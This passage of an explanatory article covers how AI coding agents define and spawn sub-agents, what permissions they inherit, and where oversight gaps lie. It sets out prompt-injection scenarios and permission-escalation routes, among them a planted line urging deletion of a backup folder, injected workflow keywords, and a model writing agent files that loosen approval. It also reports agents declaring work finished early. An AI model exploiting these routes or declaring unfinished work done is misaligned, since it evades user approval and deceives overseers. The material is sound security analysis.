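# Sub-agents defined at run time and agents registered in advance: provenance, inherited permissions and oversight

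## What an agent definition is, and who writes it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds software, usually called the harness, that runs the model in a loop: the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next round. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and uses the formula agent = model + harness. The smallest harness in the study is about 100 lines of Python with one tool, a command shell, and the largest is about a million lines. Each harness must determine which tools the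 model may call, which actions wait for a person's approval, and whether one agent may start another.

An agent that starts another is the parent, the agent it starts is the child or sub-agent, and starting one is called spawning. The most common reason to spawn a child is to save space in the parent's context, the limited amount of text a model can hold at once. A side job such as searching hundreds of files fills that space with material the parent will never use again. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual page on sub-agents for its coding agent Claude Code, recommends having a child do such work in its own context and return a summary.

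A parent agent might have permission to read and write files, run shell commands and fetch web pages. Halfway through a job, it needs a child agent to list the outdated settings in a folder of configuration files. The child only needs to read files. The parent can call a "file-auditor" that someone wrote, tested and stored last month, or it can write a new agent for the task and start it immediately.

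### The parts of a definition

An agent definition is the text and settings that turn a general model into a particular agent. In Claude Code it is a short text file with settings at the top and instructions below. A file-auditor in that format could look like this:

```
---
name: file-auditor
description: Reads configuration files and reports outdated settings. Changes nothing.
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
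model: haiku
maxTurns: 30
---

You audit configuration files. Read each file in the folder you are
given. For every outdated setting, report the file, the line and the
reason. Do not propose commands to run.
```

Only the name and description are required. The parent's model uses the description to decide when to hand work over. The `tools` line lists what the child may call (here, reading files and two kinds of search), `model` picks the language model, and `maxTurns` limits the number of rounds. Other fields can set a permission mode, which decides which actions run without asking a person, or give the child a memory that lasts between sessions. The text underneath becomes the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input. Other systems use much the same fields. *OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that lets agents create their own sub-agents,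 each defined by a model name, instructions, tools, a description and a starting memory.

The `tools` line needs the most care. If the author leaves it out, the child gets every tool that Claude Code makes available to sub-agents, including the ones that write. A list that includes the shell is not much better, because a shell command can overwrite a file as well as any editor can. One of Anthropic's samples, a code reviewer that the manual describes as read-only, may use the shell. Another, named `no-writes`, drops the two file-editing tools but keeps the shell. Unless a permission rule or a sandbox blocks the write, those samples stay read-only only if the model follows its instructions. The same manual has a more reliable pattern, a database agent whose shell commands each pass through a script that rejects writes. The file-auditor can do without a shell.

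A definition is also distinct from a running agent. Ten instances of the file-auditor can work at the same time, each with its own context. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in the specification then appears in all ten.

### From registered to generated

An agent at one end of the range has a definition that people have reviewed and keep under version control. Teams using Claude Code can check definition files into the project's repository, and administrators can deploy definitions that take priority over users' own files of the same name. People can later look up which instructions the file-auditor had on a given day.

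In practice, a registered agent nearly always works from both a fixed definition and a new task message that Claude, as the parent, writes for each delegation. A reviewed file-auditor may therefore receive the request "and correct anything that looks wrong while you are there", which no reviewer saw. Its tool list would stop it from complying, but its standing instructions might not.

In other systems, the parent also writes the definition and discards it afterwards. *Cutscene Agent* (2026), a system for producing animated 3D scenes, has preset specialists and a custom option for jobs that none of them covers. For a custom agent, the directing agent supplies a list of permitted tools and a free-form string that becomes the child's system prompt. A separate program enforces the list, runs the child up to a turn limit and cleans up, with no person involved at any step. A file-auditor made this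 way would exist for a few minutes, and the only record of it would be in whatever logs the system keeps.

The parent may instead save the definition it wrote. OpenSage puts each generated sub-agent in a pool, which a parent can search before making another. In Claude Code, when the model writes a definition into an agents folder that the harness already watches, the harness loads it within seconds and the next delegation can use it. The new file sits among the reviewed ones and has the same format. A saved definition can therefore get a name and a permanent place without anyone having read it. *Dalek* (2026), a proposal for a formal construction of agents, observes that a model can now generate new components, but the file system, the deployment script or the operator still determines whether a component survives a restart or counts as authorised.

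At the far end, the parent writes an orchestration script, a program that starts many agents and assembles their instructions as it runs. This requires little additional software. In *GenericAgent* (2026), the agent is an ordinary command-line program, so any parent with shell access can launch copies of it with a terminal command, and no dedicated manager keeps track of them.

These are points on a scale because a definition has several parts, and a system can fix each at a different time. *Holos* (2026), a large multi-agent platform, stores an agent's profile in a database in advance but picks its tools only when a task arrives. It draws them from a repository of more than 8,000 tool servers, partly at random by design, so that similar agents end up with different tools. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026), which concerns moving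 database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, produces every agent's configuration during the job. It derives each field from facts about the task or from deployment policy, so two tasks with the same relevant features should get equivalent agents. Somebody could review the rules for deriving the fields, even though nobody reviewed the particular agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues more generally that once a system makes up its course of action at run time, verification has to shift from the policy to whatever generates the policy. That is manageable when the generator is a table of rules, but much harder when it is a language model.

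Generated definitions are more common in some settings than in others. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, report that major frameworks now support automatic writing of sub-agent prompts, often as a convenience without a strict security model. Apart from coding tools, company deployments were more conservative in the first half of 2026. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls agents that modify their own prompts or create tools an emerging concern, since most enterprise agents could not run arbitrary code. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose.

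### Provenance, coupling and oversight

Arguments about generated agents tend to mix up three questions. Provenance is who or what produced a definition, from which inputs, when, and under whose authority. Coupling is how far the child agent depends on its parent for its permissions, policies, memory and lifetime. Oversight is who can inspect and stop the child, and who is accountable for what it did.

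An agent's provenance, permissions and oversight vary independently. A file-auditing agent that a colleague wrote and a committee approved has excellent provenance, but if its definition lacks the `tools` line, it has far too many tools. An agent that its parent defined at run time may have only read access. Either can run without anyone monitoring it.

*EffGen* (2026), a framework for small language models, implements coupling as a handful of settings. In its algorithm for creating a sub-agent, the child takes the parent's model. One setting determines whether the child gets all the parent's tools or a selection suited to its speciality, and another determines whether it gets the parent's memory or an empty one. It gets half the parent's limit on rounds and a share of the parent's time, divided by the number of subtasks. Cai and colleagues distinguish more options. A child may inherit all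 of the parent's memory, a selected part or none, and it may exist for one task or persist. Inherited memory matters for security because, if the parent has taken in a prompt injection (text in an agent's input that it wrongly follows as an instruction), a child with the same memory starts out with the same text.

Oversight can fail even when every sub-agent has a reviewed definition and correct permissions. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone shuts down a supervisor agent but its sub-agents keep running, invisible and ungoverned. They list as remedies a shutdown signal that passes from parent to child, a time limit on every agent and a cap on how many may run.

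### Least privilege, attenuation and the confused deputy

Least privilege and the principal are ideas from older computer security that recur throughout the debate. Least privilege is the rule that a program should run with only the permissions its job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among its design principles. The paper's glossary also defines a principal, the entity to which a system grants permissions, as "the unit of accountability". This definition raises the question of whether an agent that exists for only four minutes can be a principal.

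Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may shrink but never grow. It comes from capability systems, in which a program holds unforgeable tokens for the things it may use. As *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains, the holder of such a token can derive a weaker one to pass on, and never a stronger. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) writes the rule as a subset relation, which extends along a chain of any length:

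Cap(agent k) ⊆ … ⊆ Cap(agent 2) ⊆ Cap(agent 1)

In the running example, the parent's set is {read, write, shell, web} and the file-auditor's is {read}, so the rule holds. It would also hold if the child received all four, because every set is a subset of itself. Attenuation keeps the child's set within the parent's, but only least privilege limits it to what the child needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) combines the two and requires a delegating agent to pass on only the resources the sub-task needs.

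Li and colleagues recorded an example of this gap. GPT-5, a model since superseded, created a sub-agent to study source code without running it, but gave it a debugger and other tools for running programs. The sub-agent followed its instructions and only read the code, and nothing went wrong. The grant could satisfy attenuation and still give the sub-agent much broader access than the job required.

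The formula's second weakness is that it compares only tool names. The set {read, shell} is smaller than the parent's, but a shell on an ordinary machine can write files and fetch web pages, so the child has lost no abilities. *DelegateGuard* (2026) narrows this gap by requiring that a child's grant not exceed the parent's in purpose, data, operations or destinations for results. The number of further delegations allowed must also fall at each step. In its worked example, an orchestrator that summarises confidential contracts may create a formatter that can transform text and reply to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses the grant before the formatter receives anything.

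The confused deputy problem is named after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A time-sharing company had a compiler with permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user who knew the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing data was lost. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not specify whose authority it was using to open a given file.

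The same accident can happen with the file-auditor. Suppose one of the configuration files contains a planted line saying that the backup folder must be deleted. The auditor cannot delete anything, but it may copy the line into its report as a recommendation, and the parent, which has a shell, may act on it. The parent would then be using its user's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the line. Attenuation does not prevent this, because neither agent gained permissions. Claude Code partly addresses the problem by delivering a child's report under a header stating that instructions inside it carry no authority from the user. Reid and colleagues add a variant that requires spawning, in which an agent without a certain permission configures and launches another agent to perform the forbidden action. Attenuation does prevent this variant if the harness enforces it when the new agent is created.

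### Why some generate and others register

Builders who generate agents do so because nobody can list every job in advance. Li and colleagues compare hand-designed agents to the hand-made features of early machine learning, which gave way to methods that learned from data. On 300 tasks from a security benchmark, switching off the creation of sub-agents substantially lowered their system's success rate. The system also had to compress its own history 13.1 times per task instead of 6.4, losing detail each time. Their more dramatic result, 59.0% against 9.4% for an expert-designed workflow on 266 programming tasks, is weaker evidence because the higher-scoring agent also had a new memory system and the workflow was a fixed pipeline that could not go back for more information.

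There is also a security argument for generating agents at run time. A registered file-auditor has to serve every team that calls it, which pushes its owner towards broad permissions. A child written for one folder could have access to that folder alone, although the mismatched debugger shows that a model will not reliably limit access in this way.

The main argument for registration is that it lets people find agents, and it also gives an administrator something to revoke. Cai and colleagues note that conventional network security works well when the parties are stable and receive their credentials before deployment, which isn't true of agents that other agents create and terminate all day. Reid and colleagues want persistent identifiers that distinguish one instance from another, each tied to a named person who answers for the agent's configuration. A name alone is not enough to identify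 an agent. In one OpenSage run, the model called a sub-agent, `generic_consultant`, that did not exist, got an error, and then created one under that name.

Not all of this requires a definition to exist before the task. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, ask that every consequential action be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated and remain open to challenge afterwards. A harness could attach an owner, an identifier and a permission ceiling to a generated file-auditor as it starts, but it could not replace a person reading the instructions and trying the agent on test files beforehand. That review is probably worth little more than a strict tool list if the sub-agent can only read and report, but it may provide most of the protection if the sub-agent has a shell.

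## Claude Code: agent files and scripts written by the model

Claude Code supports both agents registered in advance and agents defined at run time, under one permission system. A team can store the file-auditor as a reviewed file, and during a session Claude can write a program that starts hundreds of agents with instructions nobody has read. The two practices overlap because Claude can also write agent files.

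### Where agent files live

Claude Code collects agent definitions from five places. If two definitions have the same name, it uses the one with the higher priority, in the order that Anthropic documents:

| Priority | Where the definition comes from | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managed settings, which an administrator deploys | The whole organisation |
| 2 | The `--agents` option, as text passed at launch | One session, with nothing saved to disk |
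| 3 | The project's `.claude/agents/` folder | One project |
| 4 | The `~/.claude/agents/` folder in the user's home directory | All of that user's projects |
| 5 | A plugin's `agents/` folder | Wherever the plugin is switched on |

A team's reviewed file-auditor in the project folder overrides a personal file of the same name, but a definition passed at launch overrides the team's. Only an administrator's version cannot be overridden. A large project may have several agents folders, in which case Claude Code uses the definition closest to the working directory. A second file-auditor deeper in the repository would therefore silently replace the reviewed one for anyone working there. The second file could have any filename, because Claude Code identifies an agent only by the `name` field inside the file.

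Beyond the fields in the earlier example, a file can remove tools (`disallowedTools`), connect outside servers that supply more tools (`mcpServers`), or attach scripts that the harness runs at set points, such as before each tool call (`hooks`). It can also load prepared instructions called skills, set the model's reasoning effort, or give the child its own copy of the repository.

Giving a child a `memory` also switches on the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so that it can keep notes. A file-auditor with a memory would therefore have the tools to change files. Claude Code ignores any field it does not recognise and shows no error in the session, so an author who writes `tool: Read` instead of `tools: Read` gets an auditor with every tool available to sub-agents. Recent versions record the mistake, but only in a debug log.

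For plugin agents, Claude Code ignores `hooks`, `mcpServers` and `permissionMode`. A plugin usually comes from someone outside the team, and these fields could run scripts on the user's machine, connect new servers or loosen the permission mode. But a hook can also restrict an agent. The manual's database agent has a shell, and a hook passes each command through a script that rejects writes. If someone moved that agent's file into a plugin unchanged, the agent would keep its shell but lose the script. The plugin's author can avoid this by shipping the hook in a separate file. Claude Code also skips an agent's hooks in a project folder that the user has not yet marked as trusted, though the agent still runs.

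### Files that Claude writes during a session

In Anthropic's quickstart, the user asks Claude to write the agent file, then opens it to check the settings. As the previous section noted, Claude Code loads a new or edited file within seconds, whether or not the user has checked it, with three exceptions. It does not watch an agents folder that did not exist when the session began, or one inside a directory that the user added to the session, and it watches no agents folders if the user launched it with slash commands disabled. In those cases the file takes effect after a restart. These exceptions look like technical limits of the file watcher rather than safeguards, although the first delays a new definition in a project that has never had one.

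An organisation that wants only known agents can deny a particular agent by name or deny the tool that starts agents. It can also run the main session as an agent whose `tools` line contains `Agent(worker, researcher)`, which permits only those two types. This restriction works only for the main session. If a child's definition contains the same line, the child may spawn agents, but Claude Code ignores the list in the parentheses. The list also identifies agents only by name, so anyone who can edit the `worker` file can change the agent that runs under that name.

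By default, children can spawn other children up to three layers below the main conversation, and Claude cannot start another while 20 are running. A session has no limit on the total number of children. An ordinary child cannot start a workflow, the second way of running agents, because the harness removes the workflow tool even if the child's definition lists it. The harness does not apply this filter to a fork, a child that copies its parent's conversation and keeps exactly the same tools.

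### Dynamic workflows

Anthropic released dynamic workflows in late May 2026. The user describes a job, Claude writes an orchestration script in JavaScript, and a separate runtime executes it in the background. With ordinary sub-agents, Claude decides what to start next after each result, but in a workflow the script controls this and keeps intermediate results in its variables, so they don't fill Claude's context.

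Two Claude Code engineers give the reasons in Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026). In a long session, Claude may declare a job finished too early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own findings when it has to judge them. It also loses details of the original goal each time the harness summarises the conversation. Separate agents with short tasks avoid much of this, and a loop in code goes through all 50 items. The engineers also argue that an orchestrator people write in advance tends to be generic because it has to handle every edge case, while Claude can now write one for the job at hand. They give no measurements to support this argument from fit.

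The main example in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is Jarred Sumner's use of workflows to translate Bun, a JavaScript runtime, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One workflow determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and the next translated the files, with hundreds of agents working in parallel and two reviewers for every file. A third step repeated fixes until the build and the tests ran clean. This produced about 750,000 lines of Rust in eleven days, with 99.8% of the existing tests passing, though the new version was not yet in production. Anthropic gives no comparison with a fixed set of registered agents, so the example shows the scale the method can reach but not whether its success depended on writing the agents at run time.

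A script for the configuration files could look like this:

```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: 'audit-settings',
  description: 'Report outdated settings in the config folder',
}

const listing = await agent('Find all configuration files in config/.', {
  schema: {
    type: 'object',
    required: ['paths'],
    properties: { paths: { type: 'array', items: { type: 'string' } } },
  },
})

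const reports = await pipeline(listing.paths, path =>
  agent(`Read ${path} and report outdated settings. Change nothing.`,
        { label: path }))

return reports.filter(Boolean)
```

The `meta` block gives the workflow a name and a description. The first `agent()` call starts one child, and the `schema` requires it to return a list of file paths in a fixed format. The call fails if the answer still does not match the format after five attempts. Then `pipeline()` starts one child for each path and includes the path in that child's instructions. If a child fails or the user stops it, its result is empty, and the last line removes it. A third function, `parallel()`, starts a set of agents together and waits for all of them to finish, which suits a step that compares every report.

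With 40 configuration files, this script starts 41 agents, one to find the file paths and one for each file. Claude wrote the prompt template for the last 40, but their full prompts did not exist until the first agent returned the paths. Anyone reviewing the script can see the template but not the paths that will be inserted into it. An instruction planted in a file name would therefore end up in an agent's prompt.

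The script also sets no tool list, so "change nothing" is only a request to the model. The registered file-auditor could not write because it had no tool for writing. Agents in a run can differ in model, type and tools, so Claude could have written a stricter script, and a good reviewer would ask for one. *A harness for every task* recommends a similar pattern, called quarantine, in which agents that read untrusted public content may not take high-privilege actions, and separate agents act on what the readers report. That would help with the planted line about the backup folder, but the agents that act would still have to treat the reports with suspicion.

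The orchestration script is easier to inspect than most programs because it can only start agents and process what they return. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, it has no direct access to files or the shell and cannot load other code. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the prompts, the settings of each agent and the number of agents.

### Limits and replay

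A workflow can run up to 1,000 agents in total, a limit unchanged since launch. At launch, it could run up to 16 at once, or fewer on a machine with few processor cores. Since version 2.1.269, 16 is only the default, and users can set the limit anywhere from 1 to 256. A single `parallel()` or `pipeline()` call accepts up to 4,096 items, but if each item needs an agent, the run reaches the 1,000-agent limit first.

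Anthropic has also added two softer controls on the size of a run, neither of which stops it. Claude now receives a guideline to aim for fewer than ten agents, or fewer than five on the cheapest paid plan, and the user's request can override it. A warning also appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens (the units in which models process text).

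A script that tries to read the current time or generate a random number gets an error, so that an interrupted run can resume. To resume, the runtime replays the script from the top, and each agent that had already finished returns its saved result instead of working again. The runtime matches agents across runs by their starting order and prompts. The first agent whose prompt has changed runs again, and so does every agent after it. A timestamp in an early prompt would change that prompt at every replay, so the saved results from that agent onward would be lost. A script that needs the date can take it as an input.

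Even without clock calls in the script, replay reuses only the results of agents that started before the first one that failed. If agents A, B, C and D started in that order and only B failed, the runtime reuses A's result and reruns B, C and D, although C and D had finished.

The ban also helps reviewers, because a script given the same inputs and the same results from its agents makes the same calls every time. Claude may make different calls when it chooses sub-agents turn by turn. The agents a script calls can still give different answers from one run to the next.

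### From a script to a command

Claude Code saves the script of every run in a file, which the user can read, compare with an earlier script, or edit and run again. The progress view lists each agent's prompt, recent tool calls and result. A generated workflow therefore leaves a better record than the custom agents in *Cutscene Agent*, at least on the machine where it ran.

To keep a script that Claude has written, the user selects the run in a list, presses `s` and picks a location. Everyone who clones the repository gets a script saved in the project's `.claude/workflows/` folder, while a script saved in the home folder is available only to that user. The saved script becomes a command, here `/audit-settings`, with a stable name that permission rules can refer to. A team can put it through code review like any other file, but Claude Code does not require this.

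Registration in this case fixes the script but leaves part of each child's definition open. A saved workflow can accept inputs, such as a list of folders, and build new prompts from them. Anthropic's engineers also suggest packaging scripts in a skill and telling Claude to treat them as templates rather than run them word for word, in which case the orchestration varies too. A reviewer of `/audit-settings`, much like a reviewer of the rules in the database-migration system, can read the generator but not the agents it will produce.

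A user can request a workflow in plain words or with the keyword `ultracode`, and a setting of the same name lets Claude decide whether to use one. Before version 2.1.210, the keyword also worked in text from other sources, including pull request comments that another service relayed into the session, so a stranger's comment could opt the session into a workflow. Claude Code now accepts the keyword only in input that a person typed.

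### The child's permission mode

Permission modes range from strict to permissive. In `plan` mode, an agent explores without changing anything. In `default` mode, the harness asks the user before an action that needs permission, and in `dontAsk` mode it refuses such actions. In `acceptEdits` mode, it approves file edits and common file commands inside the working directory. In `auto` mode, a second model acts as a classifier and reviews actions in the user's place. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the harness skips the permission prompts.

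An agent file can name a mode for the child, but the mode of the main session decides whether the harness uses it:

| Main session's mode | Mode in the child's definition | Mode the child runs in |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | The main session's |
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | Any | The main session's |
| `plan` | Any | `plan` |
| `default` or `dontAsk` | `default`, `acceptEdits`, `dontAsk` or `plan` | The definition's |
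| `default` or `dontAsk` | `auto` | `auto` if available to the child, otherwise the main session's |
| `default` or `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` | The main session's, since version 2.1.267 |

There are small exceptions. If a child's definition sets `dontAsk` and the session is in `plan` mode, the child stays in `plan`, but the harness denies actions it would otherwise have asked the user about. Members of an agent team, a separate feature in which several sessions work together, follow their own rules in `plan` mode.

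A definition therefore cannot reliably hold a child to a stricter mode. If the reviewed file-auditor sets `plan` and the user's session is in `bypassPermissions`, the auditor runs in `bypassPermissions`. Its tool list still applies, as do any rules in the user's settings that deny particular commands. Reviewers should rely on these limits and treat the mode as a preference.

In a `default` session, a child's definition can give it broader permissions than its parent has. The harness asks the user to approve each of the parent's edits, but a child with `acceptEdits` can edit files in the working directory without asking. Attenuation would prevent this, because a child could not have permissions its parent lacks. The rule on `bypassPermissions` prevents the worst case but doesn't cover this one.

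The gap matters more because Claude can write agent files. In a `default` session, Claude could write a definition that sets `acceptEdits`, and the user could approve the edit without noticing that line. Seconds later, Claude could hand work to a sub-agent whose edits need no approval. Before version 2.1.267, the file could have set `bypassPermissions` instead, so one careless approval could have produced a sub-agent that ran shell commands without asking. These scenarios follow from the documented rules, not from any reported incident, but they are a good reason for the later restriction.

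Permissions can also pass from a child agent to its parent. When a child in the background needs permission, the request appears in the main session with the child's name. If the user chooses an answer that lasts for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the parent. A user who approves a request because the narrow file-auditor seems safe may therefore also give the permission to an agent with a shell. Agents cannot pass permissions to one another by message, because no agent's message counts as the user's approval or changes another agent's settings.

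An ordinary sub-agent starts with its own system prompt, the task message and usually the project's standing instructions, but not the parent agent's conversation. A fork copies the parent's system prompt, tools, model and entire message history. Claude can start forks on its own unless the user turns the feature off. A fork has no definition of its own to review, and if the parent has already read a prompt injection, the fork's copied history includes it.

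### The PromptArmor finding

Workflow agents originally had a separate rule on permission modes. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* stated that these agents "always run in acceptEdits mode", whatever the session's mode. The session's mode was supposed to affect only the prompt before a run began.

*Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that in a test on version 2.1.168 the agents instead inherited the session's mode, including `auto` and `bypassPermissions`. A user in `bypassPermissions` who trusted the manual would have expected workflow agents to edit project files but ask before doing most other things. Up to 1,000 agents could have run shell commands, used the network and written outside the project without asking. PromptArmor published this as Anthropic was about to switch workflows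 on by default for all users, on 8 June.

PromptArmor sells risk monitoring for companies that use AI products, so it has a commercial interest in such discrepancies, and its post does not describe the test. But the claim is narrow, and anyone with the version it names could check it. Anthropic's later documentation also supports it. By late October, the sentence about `acceptEdits` was gone from the page, which now refers to the mode rules for other sub-agents. Under those rules, a child of a session in `auto` or `bypassPermissions` runs in that mode.

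Anthropic therefore seems to have corrected the manual to match the behaviour, instead of holding workflow agents to `acceptEdits`. PromptArmor's evidence suggests that the documented limit never applied to users in the permissive modes, so the correction didn't remove any protection they had. For cautious users, the inherited mode is stricter than the documented rule, because a fixed `acceptEdits` would have approved file edits even in `default` mode, where the harness normally prompts for approval.

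PromptArmor's *What is the risk of Claude Dynamic Workflows?* argues, more speculatively, that an injection could lead Claude to write a malicious workflow, and that the agents carrying it out would never have seen the injected text. They would receive only a clean-looking task, so they would have less reason than the parent to be suspicious. This is an argument rather than a test result, but it complicates the usual advice to keep the parent's memory from a child. Doing so stops an injection from spreading directly, but it also removes the evidence of where a strange instruction came from.

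### Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, at first supported only agents registered in advance and later added agents generated at run time. Developers define agents through a programming interface, and Anthropic's servers run the sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced the multi-agent feature in May, describes a lead agent that splits a job among specialists, each with its own model, prompt and tools. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, the lead agent could call copies of itself or up to 20 listed agents, each with a stored identifier and version, but it could not define new ones.

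Since October, Claude Managed Agents has supported both agents registered in advance and agents defined at run time. Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) dates the beta of workflows in the service to 9 October. Under the new configuration, described in Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the agent in charge of a session can call "predefined" agents, which a developer has created and listed, and "inline" agents, which are not saved. It can define an inline agent when it delegates a task, or write a workflow that defines inline agents and gives each one a system prompt. Both methods are on by default, but the lists of predefined agents start empty. A developer who accepts the defaults therefore gets a system that uses only generated agents, which is less cautious than the earlier approach.

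A predefined file-auditor has its own tools and connects only to the servers in its definition. An inline one uses the model, tools, servers and skills of the agent that runs the session, and the developer cannot narrow them. An inline agent therefore gets no tools its parent lacks, which satisfies attenuation, but it may get tools its task doesn't need, which violates least privilege. This weakens the security argument for generating agents, since on this platform only a predefined agent can have narrower access than its parent. Even predefined agents are not fully separated, because all agents in a session share one file system and one set of stored credentials.

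A developer who wants only registered agents has to turn off inline agents separately for delegated tasks and workflows, and list at least one agent for each. Anyone moving from the old coordinator configuration has to do this during the move, because without these settings a system that could call only listed agents will be able to write its own. The developer also cannot require approval of a workflow before it starts, only ask the agent to present its plan and wait, and nothing enforces that request.

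The service keeps a record of generated work. According to the event list in Anthropic's *Reference*, each workflow run gets an identifier, and the event for its creation includes a name, a description and the planned phases. Every agent thread that the run creates also has the run's identifier, so a developer can trace a short-lived agent to the run that produced it.

The service pins the versions of registered agents. An agent that lists version 2 of the file-auditor keeps using it after the file-auditor's owner publishes version 3, which protects a reviewed system from unchecked changes. Pinning also slows repairs. If version 2 has a dangerous flaw, someone has to update every agent that refers to it, and open sessions still keep the configuration they started with. For the same reason, an open session can keep generating inline agents until it ends, even after a developer turns them off.

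## What a child inherits in other coding agents

In Claude Code, a child's tools come from its definition and its permission mode usually comes from the session. Other coding agents use different rules. Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven agents by reading the source code of specific releases from July 2026, so anyone can check most of their claims. They did not run the agents on shared tasks or rank them. The study therefore shows which rules each program contains, but not whether a model can get around them. They warn that details such as tool counts go out of date within weeks. Newer documentation already describes different inheritance rules for three of the agents below.

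Nine of the eleven agents can start child agents. Six have distinct rules for what a child inherits: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, Nous Research's Hermes, and the independent projects OpenCode and Pi.

A child that "inherits permissions" may get its parent's tools, the rules for which actions need a person's approval, and the sandbox (operating-system limits on what its commands can reach). It may also get the parent's conversation, credentials such as API keys, and the right to start children of its own. Most of these coding agents pass on some of these and withhold others.

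### Tools

According to Gemini CLI's *Subagents*, an agent's definition file can list its tools, and the child gets only those. If the file has no list, the child gets every tool in the parent session. The file can also connect a tool server that no other agent uses, so a child may have tools its parent lacks. Google ended Gemini CLI for consumers in June 2026, so these rules now matter mainly to companies with a licence.

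Pi has no built-in way to start a child. Its developers supply one as an example extension of about 1,000 lines. The extension launches another copy of Pi as a separate process and gives it the tool list from the agent's file.

In July, Hermes kept only the toolsets that the child and the parent both had, under the rule that a "subagent must not gain tools the parent lacks". It then removed six more tools, including those for starting further children, questioning the user, writing to shared memory and scheduling later work.

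Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* now describes a simpler rule, under which the child gets all the parent's toolsets except five blocked tools, and the parent's model cannot choose which toolsets to pass on. The tool removed from the blocked list seems to be `execute_code`, which runs scripts. An older copy of *delegate_tool.py*, the file that contains the rule, blocked it on the grounds that children should reason step by step.

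Nous Research says it doesn't let the model choose a child's toolsets because the model could otherwise grant the child capabilities the parent lacks. But the intersection already prevented this, and removing the choice also stops the model from withholding a toolset. If the parent has a terminal, its file-auditor will have one too. Plugins have more control, because Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API* lets them request particular toolsets and block particular tools when they start a child.

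Mistral Vibe instead restricted which agents could become children. In the July release, a parent could delegate only to profiles tagged as sub-agents, and only `explore`, a profile for looking through code, had the tag. This stopped a parent from accidentally delegating to a profile that could write. Mistral's *Agents* now lets users define their own sub-agents, each limited to the built-in tools its file allows. These sub-agents cannot use tools from outside servers or plugins, or get broader permissions than the parent.

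Like Anthropic's samples, these tool lists leave a gap by including the shell. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of thirteen open-source coding agents, reports that OpenCode's planning and exploring agents lost most or all of their editing rights but kept the shell. Mistral warns its users about the same gap.

### Approval rules and the sandbox

Codex handles the shell problem with its sandbox. When a parent starts a child, the harness passes on the parent's sandbox and execution policy, a set of rules that allow commands, require approval for them or forbid them. The operating system enforces the sandbox, so a file-auditor in a read-only sandbox could have a shell and still not be able to change files.

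An agent file can request that sandbox with the line `sandbox_mode = "read-only"`. But according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a manual page that predates the July release, Codex reapplies the user's permission choices from the session to each new child, even if the agent's file sets something else. These choices include `--yolo`, which turns off both approvals and the sandbox. A reviewed, read-only file-auditor started from such a session would therefore lose its main limit, as it would in Claude Code under `bypassPermissions`. If the user tightens permissions halfway through a job, the same rule gives later children the tighter settings. If an action needs approval and nobody is there to give it, the action fails and the parent gets the error.

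Gemini CLI also has an operating-system sandbox, and Hermes can run its commands in a container if the user chooses one. OpenCode, Mistral Vibe and Pi have no built-in sandbox, so they rely on tool lists and approval rules to restrict their children. Pi's built-in tools run without approval. Its developers argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A child that runs as a separate process has its own conversation, but it uses the same account as its parent and can reach the same files.

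OpenCode's permissions are an ordered list of rules, each of which allows an action, denies it or asks the user. The last matching rule applies. In July, a child inherited the parent's deny rules and its rules about directories outside the project, and took the rest from its own definition. According to OpenCode's *Agents*, a child in version 2 uses its own configured permissions, which are not a subset of the parent's.

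A user's global rules still apply to every OpenCode agent, but they come first in the list, so an agent's own rules can override them. To stop all children from pushing code, a user must deny it globally and check that no agent file allows it again. The parent's own rules now control which agents it may launch, rather than what those agents can do. For example, a user can deny every sub-agent and then allow only `reviewer`.

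Mistral Vibe previously let an agent's file approve a tool permanently. Now the file can only tighten a tool's permissions, by requiring approval or forbidding its use, and Vibe ignores and reports any looser setting. A sub-agent's rules are added to the session's, so it can be more restricted than the session but never less.

By design, Gemini CLI can give a sub-agent permissions that the main agent lacks. An approval rule can apply to a single sub-agent, and the manual's example lets one called `pr-creator` push code without asking for approval, but does not give the main agent that permission.

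### Conversation history and credentials

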